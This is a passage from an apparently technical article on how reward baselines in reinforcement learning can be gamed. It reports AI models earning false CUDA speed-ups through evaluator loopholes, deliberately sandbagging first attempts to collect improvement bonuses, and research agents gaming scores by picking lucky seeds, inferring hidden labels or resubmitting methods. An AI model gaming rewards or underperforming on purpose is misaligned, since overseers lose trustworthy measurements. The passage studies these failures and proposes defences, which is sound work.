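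Later that year, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that tests programs under more varied conditions. Sakana AI now claims only that its programs outperform PyTorch's in practical applications.

Running the baseline can create a loophole. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, describes programs that do nothing but get credit for the right answer, because the evaluator reads their output from memory that still holds the reference program's output.

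The update also recommends a check that needs no baseline. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an Nvidia H100 GPU can perform at most about 990 trillion per second at the precision used. The multiplication therefore takes at least 0.138 ms, and any shorter measurement must be wrong. If the reference took 1 ms, for example, the true speed-up could not exceed 7.2 times. A developer could calculate this limit for each task and use it to cap the reward, instead of guessing the largest possible gain.

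Li and colleagues repaired their timer so that it waited for all queues, and checked that each output existed in memory. They tested programs on 1,000 random inputs instead of KernelBench's five, and had another model inspect any program whose reward jumped. After these changes, the average speed-up was 3.12 times, the median 1.42 and the maximum 120. The repairs address known exploits, but the Scaling Intelligence Lab warns that new ones keep appearing and are often harder to detect.

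### How to average ratios

Suppose that a model achieves a speed-up of 1.1 on 99 tasks and a false speed-up of 1,000 on one more. The arithmetic mean is

(99 × 1.1 + 1,000) / 100 = 11.1

and the geometric mean, the hundredth root of the product, is

(1.1⁹⁹ × 1,000)^(1/100) = 1.18

The arithmetic mean of the speedups is eleven, but none of the legitimate programs runs eleven times as fast. The geometric mean also overstates the typical speedup, but only slightly.

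Arithmetic means of ratios are misleading even when every measurement is right. If program A is twice as fast as program B on one task and half as fast on another, each program's average speed-up over the other is (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25, so each appears 25 percent faster than the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions.

CUDA-L1's arithmetic mean speed-up of 3.12 is higher than the speed-up on three quarters of the tasks. The best result, a 120-fold speed-up on one of the 250 tasks, adds 0.48 to the mean by itself. The large gains can still be real, but the median of 1.42 is a better guide to the speed-up on a typical task.

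Ouyang and colleagues use fast_p instead of a mean speed-up. It is the share of tasks on which the new program is correct and has a speed-up above p. With p = 1, this is a win rate over the reference, so a false speed-up of 1,000 counts no more than a real one of 1.1. Their paper, *KernelBench*, found in early 2025 that the best models beat the reference on fewer than 20 percent of tasks. *InCoder-32B* (2026), which describes a model for industrial code, still uses fast_1.

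A single score of 0 makes the whole geometric mean 0, so evaluators usually leave failed tasks out. A model can then look better by solving only the tasks on which it is fast. The fast_p metric does not have this weakness.

### A slow reference inflates honest gains

A large speed-up can be real and still result as much from an inefficient reference program as from a better new one. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, by another matrix. The reference carries out the full multiplication, including all the zeros. CUDA-L1's program multiplies each row of the other matrix by a single number and runs 64 times as fast.

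*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more widespread version of this problem. Modern Nvidia GPUs have special units that multiply matrices much faster with negligible loss of accuracy, and PyTorch can use them if the programmer adds one line. KernelBench's reference programs left them off, so a new program could gain a large speed-up by calling the same library with the units switched on.

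Suppose a reference program takes 10 ms without these units and 4 ms with them, and the new program takes 5 ms. The new program is twice as fast as the slow reference (a speed-up of 2) but slower than the fast one (a speed-up of 0.8).

Zhang and colleagues switched the units on and added hidden tests that multiply the usual inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The −1 test caught a program by GPT-5.5 for a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. All the original test inputs were positive, so the program returned them unchanged and recorded a speed-up of 374.

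They tested seven models in May 2026, giving each five attempts per task with no feedback between attempts. The best, GPT-5.5, fell from a geometric mean of 1.43 to 0.88 after both corrections. The slow reference usually inflated results more than the exploits did. On tasks with several operations in sequence, the faster reference cut GPT-5.5's result from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden tests cut it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster reference then cut it to 0.90.

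GPT-5.5 beat the faster reference on 65 percent of the tasks with several operations, but its geometric mean speedup on them was below 1 because it lost by larger factors than it won by. A win rate alone would not show the size of those losses.

A slow reference does little harm in GRPO training on the plain ratio, but it matters more if the reward is 1 for beating the reference and 0 otherwise. Programs that only switch on the faster units would then easily beat the reference, and the reward would saturate before the model learned anything harder.

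Optimising a reference can make it slower. When Li and colleagues compared their programs with references optimised by PyTorch's compiler, the median speed-up rose from 1.42 to 1.72 overall and from 1.28 to 1.99 on single operations. Ouyang and colleagues had already found that the compiler's overhead can outweigh its benefits on small tasks. Developers can avoid this problem by timing several references for each task and using the fastest.

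Very short tasks also distort the comparison, because starting any program on a GPU takes a few microseconds. If start-up takes 10 microseconds and a new program cuts the work from 3 microseconds to 1, the measured speed-up is 13/11, or 1.18, instead of 3. *KernelBench v0.1* therefore enlarged many tasks so that they take between 1 and 15 milliseconds.

### Rewarding thoughts that help predict text

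Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a measured gain in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting text. The model reads the beginning of a document, writes a thought c, and then predicts the next token x. The reward is

r(c) = log p(x | earlier text, c) − log p̄(x | earlier text)

where p is the current model and p̄ is a slowly updated copy that predicts the token without a thought. If the copy gives the real next token a probability of 20 percent and the thought raises this to 50 percent, the reward is log 2.5, or 0.92. A thought that lowers the probability to 10 percent earns −0.69.

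The document determines which token is correct, so the model can't earn more by being confidently wrong. The reward is also limited because no probability exceeds 1. A thought in this example can earn at most log 5, or 1.61, so an exploit comparable to a 374-fold speed-up is impossible.

After each training step, the copy's parameters move 0.1 percent of the way towards the current model's:

φ ← 0.999 φ + 0.001 θ

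Here φ stands for the copy's parameters and θ for the model's. After 200 steps, the length of several experiments, the starting model still has a weight of 82 percent in the copy. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that the model would drift too far from a frozen copy, and that a copy updated without delay would shrink the rewards towards zero. They also say that the delay reduces reward hacking.

Their formulas imply, however, that the copy has no effect on training. The model writes a group of thoughts, usually 16, for the same text, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward. All the thoughts share the same log p̄, so it cancels, just as a stored baseline does under GRPO. This leaves an absolute reward, log p(x | earlier text, c), and the model would gain nothing by lowering the copy's predictions. When the researchers varied how quickly the copy follows the model, average accuracy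 stayed between 38.8 and 39.5 percent, and the formulas imply that even these small differences should be due to chance.

The cancellation also means that a thought can be reinforced even if it makes prediction worse. If four thoughts earn −0.8, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3, the last gets an advantage of +0.33. Hatamizadeh and colleagues defend this by arguing that making the least harmful thought more common raises the average reward. They are right, but the policy has to write a thought every time, so it can't learn to skip thinking when it doesn't help.

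The method improved Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on tests of mathematics and science:

| Training | Average before post-training | Average after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| More ordinary pretraining on the same text | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |

Writing thoughts takes a lot of computation, so it is fairer to compare RLP with ordinary pretraining on more text. With 35 times as much text, ordinary pretraining reached 38.0 on a slightly different average, compared with 43.4 for RLP. The gain therefore doesn't come from extra computation alone. But none of these comparisons tests the effect of the baseline, since an absolute reward would have produced the same updates.

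On a 12-billion-parameter model, RLP raised the average from 42.8 to 61.3. After the versions with and without RLP received the same post-training, the gap shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8, so post-training evidently teaches much of the same ability.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues report no reward hacking. They read 50 randomly chosen thoughts and found them relevant, and the trained model predicted ordinary text better. Still, helping to predict the next token is only a proxy for good reasoning. One thought, about a news report on a school ornament competition, suggested that the next sentence would add a detail such as what the winners receive, which may well help prediction without involving much reasoning. In another experiment, average accuracy was 11.5 percent with thoughts limited to 64 tokens and 42.2 percent with a limit of 2,048, compared with 34.0 percent for the untrained model.

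### The share of a gap closed

A gain of two points can be large or small depending on how much improvement was possible. Performance gap recovered (PGR) takes this into account:

PGR = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

A PGR of 0 means no improvement over the baseline, and 1 means that the method matches the ceiling. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, accuracy peaked at 72.63 percent with the judge alone, 74.74 percent with a critic, and 77.30 percent when training used the known answers. The critic therefore recovered

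(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45 percent

of the gap. Kenton and colleagues themselves call the absolute effect small.

A narrow gap also magnifies measurement errors. If the critic's true accuracy were at the lower end of its 95 percent interval, 73.69 percent, the PGR would be 23 percent. If instead the ceiling were at the lower end of its interval, 75.85 percent, the PGR would be 66 percent.

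On a single dataset, PGR gives the same ranking as accuracy, because PGR is accuracy minus one constant, divided by another. The normalisation matters when developers combine results from several datasets, because it determines how much a point of accuracy counts on each.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI research agents try to maximize performance gap recovered (PGR). The agents had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The weak model's accuracy was the baseline, and the accuracy of the strong model trained on correct labels was the ceiling. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

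The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest result, and some worked out hidden labels from small changes in their score. On mathematics, one agent ignored the weak model and chose the most common answer to each problem, which was often right. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, but they detected and disqualified the entries that used them, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

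Tests on other tasks give a better idea of how much the agents had achieved. Their best method for chat data reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made programming results worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure, the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise.

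In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a similar target that covered several benchmarks. They scored a method on each benchmark by the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares. In the speed tests, a geometric mean reduces the influence of one huge result. Here it also prevents an agent from neglecting a benchmark, because shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an arithmetic mean of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0.

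This makes small gains just above the baseline very valuable. If the third share rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the geometric mean rises from 0.20 to 0.25, so a lucky measurement can raise the score substantially. Chen and colleagues caught agents resubmitting unchanged methods in the hope of a better score. They excluded 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs for this and other forms of cheating. The best methods still beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten problems studied, including deception and sycophancy, so the gains were not confined to the benchmarks in the target.

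Hidden data can expose false gains even when the visible measurement is exact. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI agents to improve predictions on a public test set with a planted shortcut that did not work on hidden data. AI judges classed 57.1 percent of runs as reward hacking. On the tasks that measured prediction error, the median increase in error from public to hidden data was 1.005 for these runs and 0.012 for the others. The judges had seen the hidden results, so the difference partly reflects how they classed the runs. Telling the agents not to use such shortcuts lowered the hacking rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

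## How the baseline can be gamed

Most of the exploits described so far raise the score of the new output without improving it. A policy can also increase its reward by weakening the baseline, even when every score is accurate. For example, a model that turns a draft worth 6 points into an essay worth 7 gets a reward of 1. If it starts from a draft worth 2 and submits the same essay, it gets a reward of 5.

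There are several ways to get such an undeserved gain:

| Route | What it changes | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Worse first attempts | The score from which the gain starts | A baseline stored before training, or separate credit for each attempt |
| Outliers in a group | The mean and spread of the group's scores | Discounting suspicious scores before computing the baseline |
| A known opponent | How well the output fits one opponent and one judge | Several opponents, some kept for testing |
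| Easy comparisons | Which tasks and baselines count | A fixed task list and the strongest available baseline |
| Holding back | The baseline for the next round | A baseline that does not follow past performance |

### Worse first attempts

In self-correction training, the policy answers a problem, gets an instruction to look for mistakes, and answers again. Suppose that the first attempt earns r₁, the second earns r₂, and the improvement earns a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁). The total is

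r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 + α)r₂ + (1 − α)r₁

If α is greater than 1, a higher score on the first attempt lowers the total reward. With α = 2 and a second attempt that scores 0.7, the total is 1.5 if the policy makes an honest first attempt and scores 0.6, but 2.1 if it deliberately scores 0. Deliberately performing below one's ability is called sandbagging.

A bad first attempt may also make the second one worse, because the policy has less to build on. If each point lost on the first attempt costs κ points on the second, sandbagging still pays as long as

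κ < (α − 1)/(α + 1)

The limit is 1/3 for α = 2 and about 0.82 for α = 10. With a large bonus, sandbagging can therefore increase the reward even if it seriously damages the final answer.

Developers reward improvement between attempts because ordinary training rarely teaches models to correct themselves. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared two reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while later reflection added only 0.1 and 0.3 points. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) rewarded only the second attempt and found that both attempts improved but the gap between them did not grow, because the model had learned to answer well the first time and then leave its answer unchanged.

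Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards the second attempt while a strong KL penalty keeps first attempts close to the starting model's. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds the improvement bonus. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value of α above 1 and used 10 for both mathematics and programming. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the totals are then:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Total reward |
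|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

A policy that can answer correctly on its first attempt could receive a reward of 11 instead of 2 by answering incorrectly first and correctly second. The published results show no clear sign of this. On the MATH benchmark, first-attempt accuracy was 60.0 percent with or without the bonus, and the bonus raised second-attempt accuracy from 62.6 to 64.4 percent. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, first-attempt accuracy was 52.4 percent, about two problems below the starting model's 53.7 percent.

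The likely reason is how SCoRe assigns credit. Kumar and colleagues used only the immediate reward of each attempt, so the update for the first attempt depends on r₁ and never on the bonus. The second attempt gets

r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 + α)r₂ − αr₁

By the time the policy writes the second attempt, r₁ is fixed, so the term −αr₁ is an ordinary subtracted baseline and doesn't change the expected gradient. With this credit assignment, the bonus has the same average effect as multiplying the second attempt's reward by 11, although Kumar and colleagues describe it as a reward for progress.

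The protection disappears if the first attempt also gets credit for later rewards. With a discount factor γ, the first attempt's return is

r₁ + γ[(1 + α)r₂ − αr₁] = (1 − γα)r₁ + γ(1 + α)r₂

Sandbagging can increase the total reward whenever γα is greater than 1, because the coefficient of r₁ is then negative. Kumar and colleagues tried γ = 0.8, but with α = 1, so the product stayed below 1. That policy failed in the opposite way, by no longer correcting its answers. With the same γ and α = 10, the coefficient of r₁ would have been −7.

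In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) reimplemented SCoRe with α = 10 and separate rewards for each turn. First-answer accuracy rose from 53.3 to 55.3 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0 to 32.9 percent for Gemma-2 9B. Other training methods raised Gemma's first-answer accuracy to about 37 percent. SCoRe may have fallen short because it spends half its training keeping first answers close to the starting model's, even if the model wasn't deliberately giving weak first answers.

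### When first answers collapse

The clearest case of sandbagging comes from *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues, 2026). The paper's 4-billion-parameter model was trained to draw a box around part of an object in an image, such as the handle of a mug. It draws a first box, criticises it and then draws a final one. The score is the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover, so it runs from 0 to 1.

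In one version, the improvement reward was max(0, r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the first and final boxes. The first box's score rose early in training, then collapsed towards zero as the model learned to draw bad first boxes. Because the model wrote both boxes in one output and GRPO gave that output a single advantage, the tokens of the first box received credit for the later improvement, a problem SCoRe avoids.

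The formula above fits this result. If the first box also earns its own score, a bonus with α = 1 cancels that score, so the model gets no net reward for drawing a good first box. If the first box earns no score of its own, drawing a worse one increases the total reward.

The full method adds an outside score b, which the researchers computed before training by running another model, SAM3, on every example:

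improvement reward = max(0, r₂ − max(r₁, b))

Suppose the outside score b is 0.5 and the final box scores 0.7. Lowering the first score from 0.6 to 0 raises the improvement reward only from 0.1 to 0.2, because b then becomes the baseline. The model also loses the 0.6 reward for the first box. With this reward, the quality of the first boxes stayed stable.

The outside score, b, doesn't have to come from an excellent model, but it limits the protection. When the first box scores below b, any improvement to it earns full reward. Between b and r₂, the bonus still falls by as much as the first box's own reward rises, so improving the first box further earns nothing extra. Mehrab and colleagues suggest that a constant might work instead of SAM3's scores, but they didn't test one.

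Abbasloo and Cheng report that models in their own code made the first answer worse so that there was something to correct, but they give no details of the run. Their published method trains a model to answer a question, argue against its answer, judge the objection and then answer again. The reward includes 1 point for a correct first answer, 0.4 for judging the objection correctly and 1 for a correct final answer. The reward for a correct final answer doubles if the first answer and the answer proposed in the objection were both wrong.

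With these numbers, a model gains nothing by sandbagging. A model that is right throughout scores 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4. A model that starts with a wrong answer and corrects it scores 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 if the objection was also wrong, and only 1.4 if the objection was right. First-answer accuracy rose by 2.3 points for Qwen and 9.9 for Gemma. Rewarding the first answer at full weight is therefore a simple defence, but developers have to check the total reward for every combination of outcomes.

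### First answers that stop improving

A reward can neglect the first answer without making sabotage profitable. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Confident First, Reflective Second*, study models that answer a question about a video, look at more frames and then confirm or change the answer. Let a be the accuracy of first answers, ρ the share of wrong answers that the second look repairs, and δ the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

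final accuracy = ρ + (1 − ρ − δ)a

gain over the first answer = ρ − (ρ + δ)a

Suppose revision corrects 30 percent of wrong first answers (ρ = 0.3) and makes 10 percent of correct ones wrong (δ = 0.1). Each added percentage point of first-answer accuracy then raises final accuracy by only 0.6 points and reduces the gain by 0.4 points. If first-answer accuracy falls from 60 to 50 percent, the gain rises from 6 to 10 points, while final accuracy falls from 66 to 60 percent.

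These formulas hold ρ and δ fixed, which probably understates the incentive to sandbag, because a model can fix a deliberate mistake much more easily than a genuine one.

In the experiment, ordinary training paid for a correct final answer and added a bonus for each repaired mistake. First answers stalled on all three benchmarks while the gain increased:

| Benchmark | First answers before and after | Gain before and after, in points |
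|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 60.4% → 60.3% | −0.3 → +0.5 |
| MLVU | 65.9% → 65.9% | −0.4 → +1.9 |
| LongVideoBench | 58.3% → 57.9% | −0.7 → +3.3 |

This is neglect, not collapse. Final accuracy rose on every benchmark, and the first answers got at most slightly worse.

Lin and colleagues then credited the first answer only for its own correctness, which raised its accuracy on Video-MME by 0.7 points. They ran each configuration once, so a difference this small could be chance. Their full method reached 64.2 percent on first answers and 64.5 percent on final answers, compared with 60.8 percent for final answers under ordinary training. Most of the gain came from two other changes. One reinforced answers that the original model already got right, and the other removed the part of each update for the second look that conflicted with the update for the first answer. Separate credit removes the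 incentive to neglect the first answer, but the two stages share parameters, so training one can still harm the other.

### Baselines that the first attempt cannot lower

A frozen baseline closes this route completely. If a stored score b replaces r₁ in the bonus, the total becomes

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − b)

The first attempt now has a coefficient of 1 whatever the value of α, so sandbagging only loses points. The score b could come from the starting model's answer to the same problem.

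This bonus no longer rewards correction specifically, because a policy that answers correctly at once and repeats itself receives as much reward as one that corrects a mistake. Developers could instead train the policy to correct stored first attempts, but the skill may not carry over. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a model on recorded corrections, it got better at correcting the starting model's answers but worse at correcting its own new ones.

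Comparing second attempts that share a first attempt avoids both problems. *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval* (2026) does this for a search agent that rewrites its query twice. It generates several second rewrites from each first rewrite and compares them only with one another. Suppose that one first attempt scores 0.6 and leads to second attempts scoring 0.6 and 0.8, while another scores 0 and leads to 0.5 and 0.7. Rewarding improvement gives the first pair 0 and 0.2 and the second pair 0.5 and 0.7, even though the second pair has lower scores. Subtracting each pair's mean instead gives both pairs −0.1 and +0.1. The first attempt's value comes from the average reward of the second attempts that follow it, so a poor start that leads to poor results gets little credit.

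Longer tasks offer another version of the exploit. An agent that earns points for every improvement, and loses none for damage, can break something and repair it repeatedly. *ProCredit* (2026) pays for the change in progress at every turn and charges for lost progress at the same rate. If P_t is the progress after turn t, the payments add up to

c(P₁ − P₀) + c(P₂ − P₁) + … + c(P_T − P_(T−1)) = c(P_T − P₀)

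Breaking and repairing cancel out, so only the starting and final states matter. The task sets the starting state P₀, so the agent cannot lower it. Successful runs always score higher than failed ones, and the best policies stay the same as long as the task is solvable.

### Outliers in a group baseline

A single inflated score can raise a group baseline enough to penalize honest answers. Suppose a policy samples one exploit that scores 7, two honest answers that score 3 each and one poor answer that scores 2. The mean is 3.75, so the honest answers get advantages of −0.75. With a fixed baseline of 2.5, they would get +0.5.

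But the invariance proof applies here too, and on average the two baselines have the same effect. To see why, suppose that the policy has one adjustable preference, or logit, for each type of answer and currently gives the exploit a quarter of the time, the honest answer half the time and the poor answer a quarter of the time. An update changes the preference for type j in proportion to

(sum of the advantages of type j) − π_j · (sum of all advantages)

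The second term appears because the probabilities must sum to 1. With the fixed baseline, the advantages sum to 5. The honest answers contribute +1 in total, and subtracting their half of the second term, 2.5, leaves −1.5. With the group mean, the advantages sum to zero, and the honest answers again end up at −1.5. They lose probability because the exploit scores higher, whether their own advantage is positive or negative.

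The difference appears when developers detect the exploit and stop rewarding it. If they set its advantage to zero after computing the group mean, the other answers keep the distorted baseline:

| Treatment of the exploit | Poor | Honest | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted, group mean | −1.75 | −1.50 | +3.25 |
| Counted, fixed baseline of 2.5 | −1.75 | −1.50 | +3.25 |
| Advantage set to zero, group mean unchanged | −0.94 | +0.13 | +0.81 |
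| Left out before computing the mean | −0.67 | +0.67 | 0.00 |
| Advantage set to zero, fixed baseline of 2.5 | −0.63 | +0.75 | −0.13 |

In the third row, the preference for the exploit still rises more than the preference for the honest answer, even though the exploit's own advantage is discarded. Its score raises the mean enough to put every other answer below average, and the exploit gains some of the probability they lose. The invariance proof doesn't cover this case because the decision to discard an advantage depends on the output. A fixed baseline does help here, and so does leaving the exploit out before computing the mean.

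Under GRPO, the exploit also shrinks the differences between the other answers' advantages, as the false speed-ups did. An honest answer's advantage is 0.52 higher than the poor answer's here, but it would be 2.31 higher if a third honest answer replaced the exploit.

If the exploit goes undetected, a different baseline won't solve the problem, and developers have to change the reward. In Li and colleagues' toy example, the policy abandoned the correct action for the brief one under every form of baseline. They propose rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct. When Qwen3-4B was trained on mathematics problems, this raised the share solved within four tries to 58.1 percent, from 22.0 percent when the rewards for correctness and brevity were simply added.

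### Discounting suspicious scores first

*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method around the third and fourth rows of that table. It gives every output a training score and a second score, and treats a training score well above the second as a warning. The excess determines a reliability weight between 0 and 1, which is used to calculate the group's centre and scale. An output with a low weight therefore has little influence on the baseline, and its own advantage can never exceed its weight. If a whole group looks unreliable, its update also shrinks.

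The analysis of a single outlier shows why the order matters. Suppose seven outputs score 0 and one suspicious output, with a reliability of 0.05, scores much higher. Ordinary GRPO gives each of the seven an advantage of −0.38, and reducing the outlier's own advantage afterwards doesn't change that. With STAR-GRPO, the outlier's advantage is at most 0.05, and the other advantages are within about 0.007 of zero.

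The main test trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions. GPT-4o mini graded the answers against a rubric, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite graded them without one. An answer kept its full weight until the rubric grade was 0.16 higher than the other. With a gap of 0.2 the weight was about 0.49, and with a gap of 0.3 it was about 0.07. A third judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, took no part in training and provided the independent score:

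| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Share of criteria credited only by the training judge | 24.6% | 22.0% |

The independent score rose while the training score fell slightly, as expected if the method reduced reward hacking. But STAR-GRPO also used information from a second judge, which ordinary GRPO did not. Averaging the two judges' grades might have improved the independent score as much. Comparing STAR-GRPO with a version that applies the same weights after normalisation would show how much the corrected baseline contributes.

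A second experiment created a loophole by passing the policy's token IDs directly to a reward model with a different vocabulary. Ordinary training raised the reward from −1.9 to 9.6 while answers grew to the maximum length. STAR-GRPO trained on a score computed from properly converted text, and that score rose from 3.1 to 4.9. Most of the protection may have come from replacing the corrupted score with the clean one as the training target.

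Tian and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two scores can't be used to detect an exploit that raises both by the same amount. For example, two judges that both give confident writing higher scores would score a confident but wrong answer similarly, so it would keep its full weight.

### Known opponents

A fixed baseline can't get weaker, but a policy can still learn to exploit patterns in its answers. If the stored answers are always short, or always end with a question, the policy may find a style that beats those answers and few others. Its win rate then overstates its quality.

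Automatic benchmarks can also be gamed, because their opponents and judges are often public. Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues showed in 2024 that outputs without any relevant content can win benchmark comparisons. AlpacaEval had already added a correction for length by then, and Arena-Hard-v2.0, from 2025, can adjust for both length and formatting. Such corrections reduce the advantage of long answers, but they don't stop outputs that manipulate the judge in other ways. Arena-Hard-v2.0 also introduced new prompts, opponents and judges. New opponents and judges make old exploits less useful until someone adapts them.

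Results can depend heavily on the opponent even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Abbasloo and Cheng measured how often a model kept a correct answer when another model argued against it. Across 17 opponents, the rate varied by 56 percentage points for the untrained Qwen model and by 11 points for the same model after their training. A test with only one opponent could have made the untrained model look either robust or easily swayed. Developers can guard against this by training with a mix of opponents and holding some out for the final test, preferably along with a separate judge.

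A policy that also writes its opponent's text may learn to make that text weak, because weak opposition is easier to overcome. Abbasloo and Cheng have a model generate objections to its own answers, but they never reward it for the objections or train it to produce them. The model also generates them without access to the correct answer, so it can't limit weak objections to cases where they are safe. This removes the direct incentive to weaken the objections, but they may still change because the same parameters produce both the objections and the trained answers.

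### Easy tasks and weak baselines

In ordinary training, a policy has to take whatever prompt comes next, but an agent that can choose its tasks can look for ones where the baseline is weak. Suppose an agent can choose which program to speed up. One program runs five times as fast after a trivial change of settings, while another is already well written and runs 1.25 times as fast after days of work. If the reward is the speed-up, the agent should always choose the first, even if the speed-up is measured accurately and the agent uses none of the timing exploits described in the previous section.

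Developers can stop an agent from choosing only tasks with weak baselines by giving it a fixed list and counting skipped tasks as no improvement. If the agent must be free to choose its tasks, they can reward the value of the result, such as the total computing time saved, instead of the ratio of the new program's performance to the old one's.

Developers have a similar choice when they report results, and a weak baseline can make a method look much better than it is. SCoRe's final accuracy of 64.4 percent on MATH shows how much the choice matters:

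| Baseline | Accuracy | SCoRe's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model's second attempt | 41.4% | 23.0 |
| Starting model's first attempt | 52.6% | 11.8 |
| First attempt after training on single answers | 61.8% | 2.6 |

The instruction to look for mistakes led the starting model to change many correct answers to wrong ones, so its second attempt was worse than its first and is a very weak baseline. Kumar and colleagues report all of these figures, but their summary emphasises a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, from losing 11.2 points between attempts to gaining 4.4. The last row is the most useful for deciding whether to train a model to correct itself, but a lead of 2.6 points on 500 test problems is uncertain.

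Choosing between models by their gain causes the same problem. On Video-MME, Lin and colleagues' ordinary method gained 0.5 points and their improved method gained 0.3, but the ordinary method's final accuracy was 3.7 points lower. Reporting the starting score, the final score and the score of the strongest simple alternative makes such mistakes easy to spot.

### People paid against a baseline

People have exploited baselines in much the same way. In demand response programmes, grid operators pay customers to use less power than usual, so they need an estimate of usual consumption. Rumford Paper, a mill in Maine, normally generated much of its own electricity. According to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, in 2007 the mill cut its own generation during the days that set its baseline and bought more power from the grid. It then resumed normal generation and collected payments for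 reductions it had not made. In a 2013 settlement, it agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return about $2.8 million.

The mill's high consumption during the baseline period corresponds to a deliberately bad first attempt. The programme did not update the baseline on days when the mill sold reductions, so the mill kept the inflated figure in place by selling them continually. Freezing a baseline therefore isn't enough if the participant can influence it beforehand. A stored answer from the starting model is safer because the model produced it before any training on the bonus.

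A baseline that follows past performance creates a different problem, known as the ratchet effect. A factory that beats its target this year gets a higher target next year, so its managers have a reason to hold back. Martin Weitzman analysed this in 1980. Suppose that a worker earns a bonus of B for each unit above the target, and that the target moves a fraction λ of the way towards actual output every year. One extra unit this year raises next year's target by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on. If the worker discounts future income at a yearly rate d, the extra unit is worth

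B · [1 − λ/(d + λ)] = B · d/(d + λ)

At a discount rate of 10 percent, the worker keeps a sixth of the bonus if the target closes half the gap each year, and two thirds if it closes 5 percent of the gap each year.

Moving baselines in ordinary training don't create this incentive. A GRPO update doesn't reward or penalize an output for its effect on later baselines. The same is true of the rising references in *Writing-RL*, because the policy receives the reward for each comparison separately.

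The ratchet effect matters when one agent works through many rounds and its rewards add up across them. An agent rewarded for each gain over its latest result could earn more by releasing improvements slowly, if each round's bonus is capped and it discounts later rewards only slightly. If the target also falls after a bad round, the agent could earn still more by alternating between poor and good results. Measuring every round against the same stored baseline and rewarding the final result only once removes both incentives. However, a fixed baseline may eventually saturate, and developers then have to replace it between runs, when the agent can no longer benefit from having held back.
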